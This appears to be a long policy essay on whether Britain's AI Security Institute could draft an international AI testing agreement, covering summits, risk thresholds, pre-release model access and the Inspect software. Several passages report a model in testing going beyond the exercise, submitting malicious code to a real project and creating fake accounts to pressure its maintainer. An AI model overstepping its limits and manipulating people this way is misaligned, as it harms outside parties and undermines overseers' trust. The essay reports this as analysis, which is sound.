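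As host of the 2025 Paris summit, France renamed the event an "AI Action Summit" and shifted the emphasis to investment and economic opportunity. Organisers put discussion of Bengio's scientific report in a back room, and sessions on emerging security threats took place in hotels around the city. The organisers' draft statement leaked on the first morning, and RUSI describes it as vague, with only a cursory mention of Bletchley's aims. The Times reported that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations. So France controlled the drafting as host, but the United States, the state with the most leverage, influenced what the draft could include.

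Britain declined to sign the declaration. The government said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't go far enough on the harder questions of national security. The United States also refused, which many observers attributed to the wording on diversity and inclusion.

Critics of the British decision didn't accept the explanation. Rachovitsa thinks the joint refusal made Britain's turn towards Washington's priorities obvious. Kyle renamed the institute within days, which supports this reading. But the government's stated reasons are more believable than its critics allow. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who regretted how little the summit did about extreme risks, also thought the text had no firm commitments. And Kyle had said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic", which suggests he still cared about the subject. The government may well have disliked the text and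 also been glad to side with the United States.

Which motive was stronger doesn't matter much to the question of who drafts, because neither depends on a test result. The decision belonged to ministers, who considered both the declaration's text and an alliance, and the institute's scientists would have had to accept it whatever they thought of the declaration. A foreign government deciding whether to trust Britain with a draft has to judge the ministers as well as the institute.

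The Paris declaration supports the case for leverage less than it first appears to, though. If The Times was right, the United States got France to remove three subjects from the text and then refused to sign it. The United States used its leverage to keep things out of the declaration, but it didn't get a text it wanted, and it doesn't seem to have tried very hard to write one.

### Drafts by states with little leverage

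The obvious objection to the view that drafting simply follows power is that weak states have sometimes produced texts that strong ones accepted. A standard example from the law of the sea negotiations is Tommy Koh of Singapore, a country with very little power to coerce others.

Tallberg argues that states electing a chair can protect themselves by choosing one from a country whose preferences are weak or close to the middle. A small state with no AI industry may therefore be an attractive choice. Having no industry deprives it of leverage, but also means it has little to gain from cheating. The other states lend it authority over the text but keep the right to reject what it writes. Blavoukos and Bourantonis, who studied four UN cases, explain a chair's success by its mandate, its resources and the formal constraints on it, especially the decision rules. These can be favourable even if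 the chair's country is weak by all the usual measures of power.

In *Trust in Chairs of Global Climate Negotiations* (2020), Walker and Biedenkopf link the control that parties give up to their trust that the chair is competent and will act in everyone's interest. The institute could help Britain show competence, but it can do little to persuade parties that Britain would act in everyone's interest, because Britain has strong preferences and has published them as guardrails. Britain would therefore be a poor candidate in an election for a neutral chair. It will chair the G20 by rotation, so it can be less neutral than Singapore was, but it will still need everyone's agreement at the end.

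Climate negotiations also provide some evidence that office can matter when leverage hasn't changed. The UN talks broke down in Copenhagen in 2009 and reached agreement in Cancún a year later. According to *The 'power of process'*, power and interests stayed largely constant between the two meetings, and much of the difference came from how the host government and the UN managed the talks. Other things could have changed in that year, and embarrassment over the first failure may have made countries more willing to agree, so this evidence is only suggestive. It's still encouraging for Britain, which has a better chance of running a good process than of gaining more leverage than the United States.

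The second view may explain too much, since a strong state's drafting can always be attributed to leverage and a weak state's to office. But it does rule out other governments adopting a draft from a state with no office and little leverage just because its experts know the most. A few clear cases of this would seriously weaken the view.

A crisis could also change how much leverage matters. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that disasters shorten the time for decisions and weaken vetoes, as the Chernobyl accident did for nuclear safety rules. They want governments to prepare "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks now and to give AI institutes formal roles in responding to a crisis. After a serious accident, a government that had refused every draft for years might accept one that was ready. Britain could have that draft prepared, and the institute's work would be a large part of what made it usable.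 But such an accident may not happen during Britain's presidency.

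## The view that expertise earns the technical annex and not the political text

People who hold the third view think the first two are right about different parts of an agreement. They think a technical body should write the measurement methods, because a bad method will fail no matter who proposes it. Governments, in their view, should write the parts that set out which states take on duties and what follows a breach, because those parts divide up burdens, and no test can show who ought to bear them.

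The British government mostly talks as if it agrees with this view. Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments", according to the Prime Minister's Office. The institute presented its report on trends in frontier AI as data for decision-makers rather than policy recommendations, Computer Weekly noted. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the same distinction in *Guardrails for growth*, which says that researchers should inform decisions about which risks society should accept, but that those decisions "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament".

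It is a sensible division in principle. The trouble is that a single sentence of an agreement can contain both kinds of decision.

### One clause, eight choices

Suppose Britain proposes this:

> No Party shall permit the release of a frontier model whose capability for cyberattack exceeds the danger threshold until an approved tester has examined the model and its safeguards. If the model fails, the Party shall prevent its release. A Party may exempt models needed for national security. The Parties shall review the threshold every year.

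Before anyone can apply the rule, the drafters have to decide which models it covers, who tests them, what the tests measure, where the threshold lies, who sees the results, what happens when a model fails, who gets an exemption and how the Parties update the rule.

The clause is also flawed because nobody knows whether a model exceeds the threshold until someone has measured it. The annex therefore needs a quick screening test for every covered model and a full examination for those that score too high. A diplomat might miss this flaw, which an experienced tester would spot immediately, and that is a small but fair argument for including testers in the drafting.

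Governments have usually decided which AI models a rule covers by counting the computing operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, while a US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose leaders included researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, defines frontier AI by what it can do and sets no fixed computing threshold. This definition is more closely tied to the danger, but a developer can't be sure in advance whether a rule based on it will apply to its model.

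The institute could show how well training compute has predicted dangerous abilities in the models it has tested. That evidence would rule out any compute threshold that misses models already known to be dangerous. The Parties would still have to decide how many harmless models they should be willing to test to catch one dangerous one.

What to measure is the question that evidence comes closest to settling. Once governments decide that the clause is about cyberattacks, the institute could write nearly all of the method: the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the scoring. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) took their evidence of cyber capability from a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. They noted that success in the simulation doesn't directly show how often real criminals would succeed.

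Government institutes have already begun to write this kind of text together. Their international network, now called NAAIMES, completed its first guidance on good practice in evaluation in July 2026, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance leaves out adversarial testing of safeguards and tests of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with tools), both of which the imagined clause would need, although NAAIMES (2026) says many of its practices apply to agents too. So the institutes have agreed on some of the easier parts of an annex, but not yet on the parts that would decide whether a model passes.

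### The judgement inside the threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a rule that compares a quantity with a value and puts whoever exceeds that value under more scrutiny. The division between experts and governments is hardest to keep when setting the value, even though the value looks like the most technical item in the clause.

For each kind of attack, Anterola and colleagues calculate expected yearly harm by multiplying the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm each success does. The harm that AI adds is the total with AI minus the total without it.

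The numbers in this example are invented. Without the model, criminals make 1,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $5 million, so the yearly harm is $100 million. With the model, they make 1,500 attempts and 4% succeed. Those 60 successes cost $300 million, so the model adds $200 million of harm a year.

The institute's tests mainly help estimate how often attacks succeed. The number of attempts depends on what criminals decide to do, and the damage from a successful one depends on the victims. Data on both are poor. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate of about $500 billion for the world's yearly cybercrime damage, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any figure.

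Now suppose every government accepts the $200 million figure. One will tolerate up to $100 million of added harm, because its hospitals have weak defences. Another will tolerate $500 million, because it expects the model to add much more than that to its economy. Given the same test results, the first government blocks the release and the second allows it.

A technical adviser could still help. Anterola and colleagues adjust the added harm for how a developer releases a model, since a model anyone can download is open to more misuse than one offered only to vetted customers. If vetting cut the added harm to a fifth, or $40 million, both governments could accept the release without agreeing on a limit. The institute could look for options like this. It could also show governments which existing models each possible threshold would catch, and leave them to choose.

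Government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in older industries, including nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, as CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* found. According to Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Britain's nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant each year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. American aviation allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can determine whether a reactor meets the British limits, but they can't derive those limits from reactor physics, because the limits depend on how much danger a society will accept in return for electricity.

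AI companies have mostly written their own thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues point out that these usually describe what a model can do, which is only a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm. Legislators have set some figures for harm itself. California and New York define a catastrophic risk partly by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and no AI test could have produced either number.

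Governments said at the Seoul summit in 2024 that they wanted to define when risks from frontier AI become severe. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had yet published an authoritative, universally accepted set of thresholds. Britain hasn't settled the matter either, since the Commons committee put the lack of definitions of acceptable harm first among ten gaps in British AI policy. If Britain brought the imagined clause to the G20, it would be asking other governments for a number that it has not chosen itself.

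### Testers and readers

An "approved tester" could be the developer's home government, a team from several countries or a private firm. Evidence about past work would rule out incompetent testers, and the institute could write the entry requirements for staff, security and computing. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed from public information, fewer than 40% had relatively stable arrangements for adversarial testing and safety audits. This shortage matters less than it may seem, because most countries have no frontier developer to test, but a government without testers would have to rely on somebody else's results.

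Other countries may not accept a tester even if it is competent. In 2024 the AI Security Institute listed access to national security expertise among the advantages of state-backed testing, but that would do little to reassure a Chinese developer. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives the example of a technical body with staff from several signatory countries, but takes no position on the body's design, calling this "primarily a political rather than technical question".

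Sharing the results raises a similar difficulty, because a report on a cyber test may contain a working attack. Testers can say which details would help an attacker, and could propose a full report for the developer, a summary for the Parties and a sentence for the public. Their advice narrows the choice, but whether Beijing may read even the summary of a test on an American model depends on relations between the Chinese and American governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes much stricter limits than the imagined clause, acknowledges that checking compliance risks leaking sensitive information.

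### Failure, exemptions and updating

The institute knows a good deal about what should happen after a failed test. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them, according to an article by Marta Granados Hernández for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). An annex could turn that experience into a procedure for repair and retesting, with realistic deadlines. Evidence can settle whether a particular repair worked, but not what other governments may do to a Party that lets a failed model be released, which could range from a public complaint to trade sanctions. The Commons committee found that Britain lacks powers to restrict or halt deployment, so at present it could not be sure of carrying out the second sentence of its own clause.

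Technical evidence helps least in negotiating exemptions. Testers can estimate what an exemption would let through, and a model owned by an army is just as able to attack a network as any other copy. But the United States and China are unlikely to accept the clause without some exemption for national security. The World Internet Conference leaves military AI out of its report, even though it recognises that military AI is an important part of the problem. The institute may be able to do no more than suggest narrow wording, such as an exemption that applies only while a model stays on government systems.

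Updating looks more promising, since testers will notice first when a test has become too easy to distinguish one model from another. But deciding that a test needs replacing is different from deciding that the Parties should tolerate more risk. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studied the similar question of who should decide when to relax a treaty limit on the computing power used for training. One option is a council of experts, but Finke argued that governments might reject its judgement because they weighed the risks differently, for instance by caring more about unemployment and less about rogue AI, or because they were more or less cautious than the council. Governments that foresaw such disagreements would be less willing to join. Finke suggested that the council could instead judge whether researchers had solved specific problems, which is close to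 the division that the third view proposes.

Finke also shows how a technical fact can supply a number in a treaty. The paper recommends that a state wishing to withdraw give four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. An engineer can check that figure, but the reason for using it is political. Finke wanted the signatories to have time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that was catching up.

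### Proposed jobs for the institutes

Researchers have proposed many tasks for government AI institutes, nearly all of them technical. The World Internet Conference wants countries to coordinate their safety evaluations so that others can compare and review the results, and to share tools and methods with countries that lack them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes regular reviews of safety standards, mutual recognition of rules, and international consultation to align national risk categories. It cites the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for rating nuclear accidents as a precedent. The scale is a good model for an annex because it rates how serious an accident is and leaves each government to decide how to respond.

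Anterola and colleagues would combine a common minimum threshold with a shared way of measuring it. Companies could set stricter thresholds, and independent auditors could compare companies before any body existed to enforce the minimum. The institutes could run the measurements, but governments would still need to choose the minimum. Anterola and colleagues say their cyber calculation "does not determine release decisions".

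Mutual recognition would mean one country accepts another's assessment of a model without repeating it. The institutes' network formed in 2024 partly to promote this, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026). Progress has been slow. Fewer than 30% of the countries in the World Internet Conference's assessment had relatively stable arrangements for recognising each other's certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

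The case for giving AI safety institutes a place in standard-setting goes back to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), which argued that they have technical staff, a mandate to work abroad and the ability to bring their national AI industry together, and are also part of government. Although the paper proposed technical cooperation, it still had to address which countries would take part, and it set out three options: the governments that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration, those governments plus China, or every country.

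The proposals for checking compliance call for engineers more than model testers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* looks for ways to confirm that researchers have stopped doing prohibited work, but does not settle what an agreement should prohibit. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes a scheme that uses special-purpose hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that the parties verify together. Computations there could check a claim without revealing the underlying data, which could make inspection acceptable to a government that won't hand over model weights. The same report predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI-enabled devices in areas such as weapons, however good the technology gets.

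### Definitions as political power

Critics of this view say that whoever writes the definitions holds political power, so experts who are given only the annex still get a large part of the agreement. An annex to a treaty normally has the same legal force as the articles.

The companies' own thresholds support this. Anterola and colleagues found that OpenAI's threshold for high cyber risk depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect from it. A model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had dropped its cyber category in the policy they examined, from February 2026. If the annex adopted one company's approach, that company's rivals would have to make most of the changes.

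British writers openly say that setting the standard would benefit Britain. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect, the institute's testing software, to become the industry norm, partly because this would give British firms "a distinct advantage". The Commons committee hopes that exporting AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems for others, will bring Britain growth and influence over AI's development. These are reasonable national aims, but a foreign delegation that reads about them will check a British annex for commercial advantage as well as for errors.

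Britain also has competitors for the job. Granados Hernández lists calls by the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind for American-led standards bodies, a G7 project under Japan, the EU's hope that its AI Act will become a global benchmark, and principles from a UN scientific panel. So many governments and companies are unlikely to compete over definitions they consider harmless. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told her he doubted that any single outside evaluator could set global standards.

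This objection seriously weakens the idea of a neutral annex. It is less of a problem for dividing the work, if drafters separate technical choices from political ones instead of separating the annex from the main text. The institute could write the test method wherever it appears, and governments could choose the threshold even though it sits in the annex. But governments would then want their own experts to check the method, so Britain would more likely share the annex with other countries than write it alone.

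### What bargaining does to an annex

The other objection is that the experts' draft of a technical annex lasts only until governments start bargaining over it. Suppose the proposed testing threshold would cover a model made by a country's leading AI company. Opposing testing altogether would look bad, but the country's delegation could ask for a slightly higher threshold, fewer tasks and a longer transition, and hardly anyone outside the negotiations would notice. A government that failed to keep a binding testing requirement out of the political text can recover much of what it lost by weakening the test in the annex. In the nuclear test ban talks that began in 1958, governments haggled for years over the number of inspections after their scientists had reported.

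Companies will join in. Finke expects those with money at stake to work hard to meet the formal conditions of an agreement, whatever its purpose. They have good reason to start while delegations are still writing those conditions.

Delegations would probably keep the institute's test but change the score that counts as dangerous, because they find it easier to change a number than to replace a method. Britain's technical work would then remain in the agreement but lose much of its effect.

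The institute could make it harder to weaken the threshold by publishing a list of the known models that the higher number would miss. Other governments might then be too embarrassed to accept the change. But the institute belongs to a ministry, and British ministers may have agreed to the higher number themselves in return for something else. In that case, they would have to decide whether to let the institute publish the list.

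## Whether access to unreleased models is Britain's to rely on

The institute can only tell other governments which models a proposed threshold would miss if it has tested those models. Its staff can buy access to models already on sale, like any other customer, and download open-weight models without permission. To test unreleased models, they need developers to grant them access before public release, known as pre-deployment access. It is the source of much of what Britain knows about frontier AI that most other governments don't. In autumn 2026 Britain lost some of this access for several weeks, after the White House intervened.

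### What a developer hands over

The institute often needs more access than an ordinary customer, who sees a model with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that it had given the institute early versions of its safeguards, models with some safeguards removed, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. Removing safeguards lets testers measure what a criminal could do after getting round them, or a foreign state after stealing the model.

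Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to vetted organisations for cybersecurity and biomedical work, is a recent example. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute tested the model without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on models for general release. The testers asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left its internet connection on, as was their normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

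Testers rarely have as much time as they would like. The British and American institutes cautioned in their November 2024 joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that they had worked for a limited period with finite resources. A developer close to a launch loses money by waiting, and results that arrive after the launch are too late to change it. Even a short delay in getting access can therefore deprive the institute of most of its influence over that release.

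The institute said in February 2024 that it would publish selected results and hold back proprietary, sensitive or national security information. It also planned to keep the details of its methods confidential, so that nobody could prepare a model to pass its tests. Three months later it published results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple, so readers could learn roughly what the best models could do but not which company had made them. It has since become more open. Developers now often describe its findings in their system cards, the documents they publish about how they tested a model, and the institute sometimes names models in its own reports.

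### Promises of access

The AI Security Institute advertises "priority access to top models" to people thinking of applying for a job. The main public arrangements behind this are:

| Date | Companies | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Early or priority access to models for research and safety work |
| November 2023 | Leading developers at Bletchley, including Meta, Microsoft and xAI | Support for government testing before and after release |
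| February 2025 | Anthropic | Mostly about AI in public services, with continued work with the institute on capabilities and security risks |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Mostly about investment and public services, with more technical information for the institute |
| December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Joint safety research, with access to the company's models, data and ideas |

The 2025 memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI are voluntary and not legally binding. Neither sets a minimum number of days for testing or requires the company to hand over a particular model. The agreement with Google DeepMind is about research, which is useful, but it doesn't promise to let the institute test every new model before release.

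The institute has tested more than 30 models without a legal right to see any of them before release. This arrangement has worked better than one might expect. Companies get free testing from people who are hard to hire, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute's pre-deployment tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities. A company that can withdraw at any time may also be more willing to show the institute embarrassing things. But the company doesn't have to give a reason for withdrawing, and the institute cannot appeal.

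### The European Commission's right to evaluate

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. It can first ask a developer for documents. If these don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

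The European Commission's powers are weakest before a model's release, when the institute does its best-known work. The EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development that a company carries out on a model before putting it on the market. Britain gets access earlier, while a finding can still change the product, but it cannot require that access as the Commission can after release.

A developer can also avoid the Commission by keeping a model out of Europe, since a law that attaches duties to selling a model does little about models not sold there. This is a realistic possibility, as Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations.

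The EU has an advantage in drafting. The agreement would need to require developers to give access to their models, and EU law already has wording for such a duty, with a procedure and a penalty. Britain has experience of testing under voluntary arrangements, but the G20 would be negotiating over something closer to the European system. British drafters would probably borrow from that system and add what they know about testing models before release.

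### How Britain lost access and got it back

In June, the Trump administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials worried that users could get round Fable's safeguards and reach Mythos's stronger cyber capabilities. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, lobbied for a British exemption, but a source told The Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of one (Koopman, *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, 2026). American officials indicated that any relaxation would probably apply to every country. Washington later lifted the restrictions.

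In July, CNBC reported that the administration was also deciding which organisations could join the companies' early-access schemes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute. Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. In the same week, OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. The Cabinet Office did not complain publicly, and told Jones that the institute "continues to collaborate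 closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" (*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026).

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The request reportedly covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

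The senior official gave Politico two reasons. First, Washington wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. Second, the developers were "American companies", and reviewing their new frontier models first had been US policy all along (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The second reason should worry Britain more, because Anthropic and OpenAI will still be American after any security review ends.

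Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, had already acknowledged that it had not received Anthropic's latest model. According to *White House tells AI giants to hold models back* (Koopman, 2026), he said the institute still had "strong relationships with all frontier AI developers" and pointed to its test of Astra. This was a fair answer to the suggestion that developers had lost interest in the institute, but those relationships don't help much if the developers' government is unwilling to let them share their models.

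The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision. The paper attributed the reversal to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan, the AI minister (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' requests for comment (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026).

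Cavanaugh and Camilleri's 17-day figure for the interruption is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. Anthropic's withholding started earlier, since the Telegraph's story came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1. It is also unclear when the White House first made its request. Butcher writes that the request prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If so, it must have come by the very beginning of September, more than three weeks before Politico found out about it.

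Access seems to have resumed. Anthropic released the next version on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The contents of Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), show that the new system card has a section on testing by the institute.

### A loan from Washington

Britain doesn't control its pre-deployment access to American models. The company has to consent and, in practice, the White House has to tolerate it. The June restrictions showed that the administration was prepared to cut off a close ally along with everybody else. A pessimist would conclude that Britain can't count on this access, which is its main technical asset. Cavanaugh and Camilleri take a milder view. They think the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted and should do more work that doesn't depend on it.

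An optimist would point to how quickly the White House changed its mind. Britain reportedly had no chance of special treatment in June, but in October a junior member of the government got the institute's access back within weeks, if the Telegraph's account is right. Companies had also kept cooperating where they could. While Anthropic held back Mythos 5.1, other developers went on giving the institute models before release, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026). And the administration had asked to be first in the queue, a much smaller demand than a permanent ban on British testing.

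The optimist is probably right that the Americans value the institute. But a quick reversal is weak evidence about who controls access, since the Americans could restore access promptly and still be able to withdraw it. The reversal may also have happened simply because American agencies had finished their reviews. Or the administration may have been warming to AI safety more generally, as its task force had said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. If so, Britain benefited from a change that had little to do with the institute.

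Reuters described the change as letting developers share models with Britain "without running afoul" of the administration. That permits companies to share their models, but they could still refuse. Nobody has published an American promise not to make the same request again.

Someone who thinks access is on loan can therefore accept nearly everything the optimist says about the institute's value. They disagree about what happens when Britain wants something that Washington opposes, which is quite likely if Burnham presses for independent checks on developers in 2027. Even without a threat from the White House, ministers would remember September and might soften a draft to protect the institute's access. There is no evidence that this has happened, but a foreign delegation could reasonably wonder whether a British text reflects what British experts think or what they think Washington will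 tolerate.

Losing access would hurt gradually, though. The institute would keep its staff, software and experience, and it could still test open-weight models, and closed ones after their release. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a tester shut out of Mythos could still learn a good deal from Fable. However, Fable's safeguards would interfere with the most important cyber and biological tests. Several months after losing early access, Britain could probably still write a sound test method. But it would have more trouble telling whether the method still worked on the newest models, and other governments would have less reason to seek its advice.

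### What would make access dependable

Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test any frontier model before it is sold in Britain, and fine companies that refuse. This would help if a developer no longer wanted to cooperate. It would work less well if the White House ordered a company to withhold a model, because the company would have to break either the British law or the American order. The easiest way to avoid that would be to delay or cancel the British launch. British businesses would then lose the model, and the institute still wouldn't get to test it before its release elsewhere.

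A statute would be more useful against informal pressure. In September the White House asked the companies to hold back models. A company with a legal duty to share them could cite that duty in refusing, or at least in asking for a formal order. The administration would then have to decide whether to fight an ally in public. A British law would also be a better basis for an international one, since other governments could see how the duty worked. But Burnham wants the international principles first, so he can't count on a statute to help him draft the Manchester Compact.

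A written American assurance would address the White House directly. The two countries' institutes have had a cooperation agreement since April 2024, but it didn't prevent the September request, so a new assurance would have to be more specific. It could set a maximum length for an American review, say ten days, guarantee the institute a minimum period before release, and commit Washington to give notice and reasons before suspending access. This administration or a later one could still abandon the assurance, but it would make a suspension visible and a little embarrassing.

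The most convincing evidence that Britain can rely on access would be access that survived a dispute, and the record so far is mixed. On 4 August the institute published a critical report on Mythos 5's behaviour in testing, and four weeks later Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. IBTimes UK notes that Anthropic gave no reason for the exclusion and did not link it to the report's findings. Retaliation seems unlikely, because the company excluded all foreign organisations, and on 23 October it published its own analysis of the incident alongside the institute's. That suggests the working relationship can survive critical findings about a product.

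Disputes with Washington are a harder test. Burnham had promised at the UN to use the G20 presidency to pursue common safety standards, and Narayan had argued in October that the leading developers couldn't be left to regulate themselves. The institute still got to test Mythos 5.2. This is encouraging, but speeches are easy to tolerate. A better indication will come in 2027 if Britain circulates a text that the White House dislikes in the same month that a major American developer releases a new model. If the institute tests that model on the usual terms, the case that its access is dependable will be much stronger.

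### Secrets at the negotiating table

Even if access is secure, Britain would still have to turn what it learns into arguments other governments can check, and confidentiality makes this difficult.

The bracketed clause would give testers "at least 30 days" with a model before its release. A British delegate might argue that two weeks would be too short, knowing from the institute's work that testers often find the worst weaknesses late. If another delegate asked for evidence, the best might be a list of which weaknesses the testers found in which unreleased models, and on what day. Developers would regard much of this as a trade secret, and some of it might help an attacker. If the British and American institutes had tested a model together, Washington would probably also expect a say in what Britain disclosed. Without sharing the list, the delegate could ask the others to trust Britain,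 but this would persuade only some of them.

Britain can still use confidential knowledge when drafting to avoid proposing a test that doesn't work or a deadline that testers can't meet, without revealing the underlying results. General lessons about testing are also much less sensitive than findings about a particular model. So secrecy limits Britain's ability to persuade more than its ability to draft, though a penholder has to do both.

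The institute has shown that it can publish findings a developer would rather keep out of the news. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The incident caused no real-world harm, but the institute still named the model and the company. A negotiator could freely cite this case, for instance to argue that an agreement should set security standards for testers, since the institute's practice of leaving internet access on contributed to the problem.

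But this case was unusual. The model had affected people outside the test, so the institute had strong reasons to disclose what happened, and Anthropic chose to publish an analysis too. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether the institute could reveal a worrying result from an unreleased model to win an argument about a treaty if the developer objected.

If Britain used a company's test results to argue for a threshold that would cover its next model, the company's lawyers might well advise it to share less in future. A competitor that had refused testing would have given Britain no results to use. The European Commission has less of this problem because developers can't lawfully refuse it access, although EU law requires the Commission to protect trade secrets.

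Britain could reduce the difficulty by asking developers to agree in advance to the release of pooled results. The institute might report, to use invented figures, that in eight of its last 12 tests the most serious weakness appeared after the tenth day. Delegates could use that figure to judge a 30-day rule without learning anything about a particular product. Pooling would work less well for narrower questions, because so few companies make frontier models. If a result described "two recent models with unusually strong cyber capabilities", people could guess which models it meant, and the companies' competitors would be among the first to do so.

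## Whether other states accept the institute's tools and methods

Other governments have less need to trust Britain's confidential findings if they can run the tests themselves. The institute made that easier in May 2024 by releasing its testing software, Inspect, for free. Anyone can copy the code, change it or build a product on it under the MIT licence, which still covered the version described in UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026). The government hoped the release would allow "a consistent approach to AI safety evaluations around the world", according to the UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform*.

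### How a test runs in Inspect

The tester starts with a dataset, usually a table of tasks with the right answer or marking guidance beside each one. In an example from the documentation for *Inspect*, UK AISI's testing software, the tasks are short stories that check whether a model can keep track of what different people believe. Hannah and Noah are on a patio with a sweater in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model is asked where Hannah will look for it, and the table lists the answer as "pantry". A question about Noah would be harder, since he left before the move and should still expect the sweater to be in the bucket.

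The solver is the part of the program that has the model do the task. The simplest solver sends the model the question and collects the reply. The solver in the example tells the model to reason step by step, gets an answer, and then has the model criticise and improve it. For a cyber test, the solver might give the model a command line inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where the model can't damage anything real if the tester has set up the sandbox properly.

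A scorer then marks the reply. It can compare the reply's text with the target, but models tend to answer the sweater question in whole sentences, so the example uses a model to judge whether the two match.

Inspect saves all of this in a log, with a summary and a record of each task. A sceptical reader can check the log to see whether the model got an answer wrong or the scorer marked a correct answer wrong. Anyone with the test can also run it on a different model by changing one name in a command.

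In a dispute over the imagined testing agreement, a government that doubted a British score could therefore ask for the test and the log. It would still need access to the model, and Britain would have to share the test, which the institute might prefer to keep confidential. A companion package, Inspect Evals, has more than 200 ready-made tests, but they are open benchmarks, and a government worried about biological weapons would most want to see other tests.

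### Who uses it

Independent testers have adopted Inspect. Apollo Research, a London company that studies deceptive behaviour in models, dropped its own framework after a three-month trial and now builds all its new tests on Inspect, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests how well models work on their own, has built a cloud platform on it. More than 240 people have contributed to the code. The AI Security Institute reported that in November 2024 the contributors, then just over 50, included other safety institutes and frontier laboratories.

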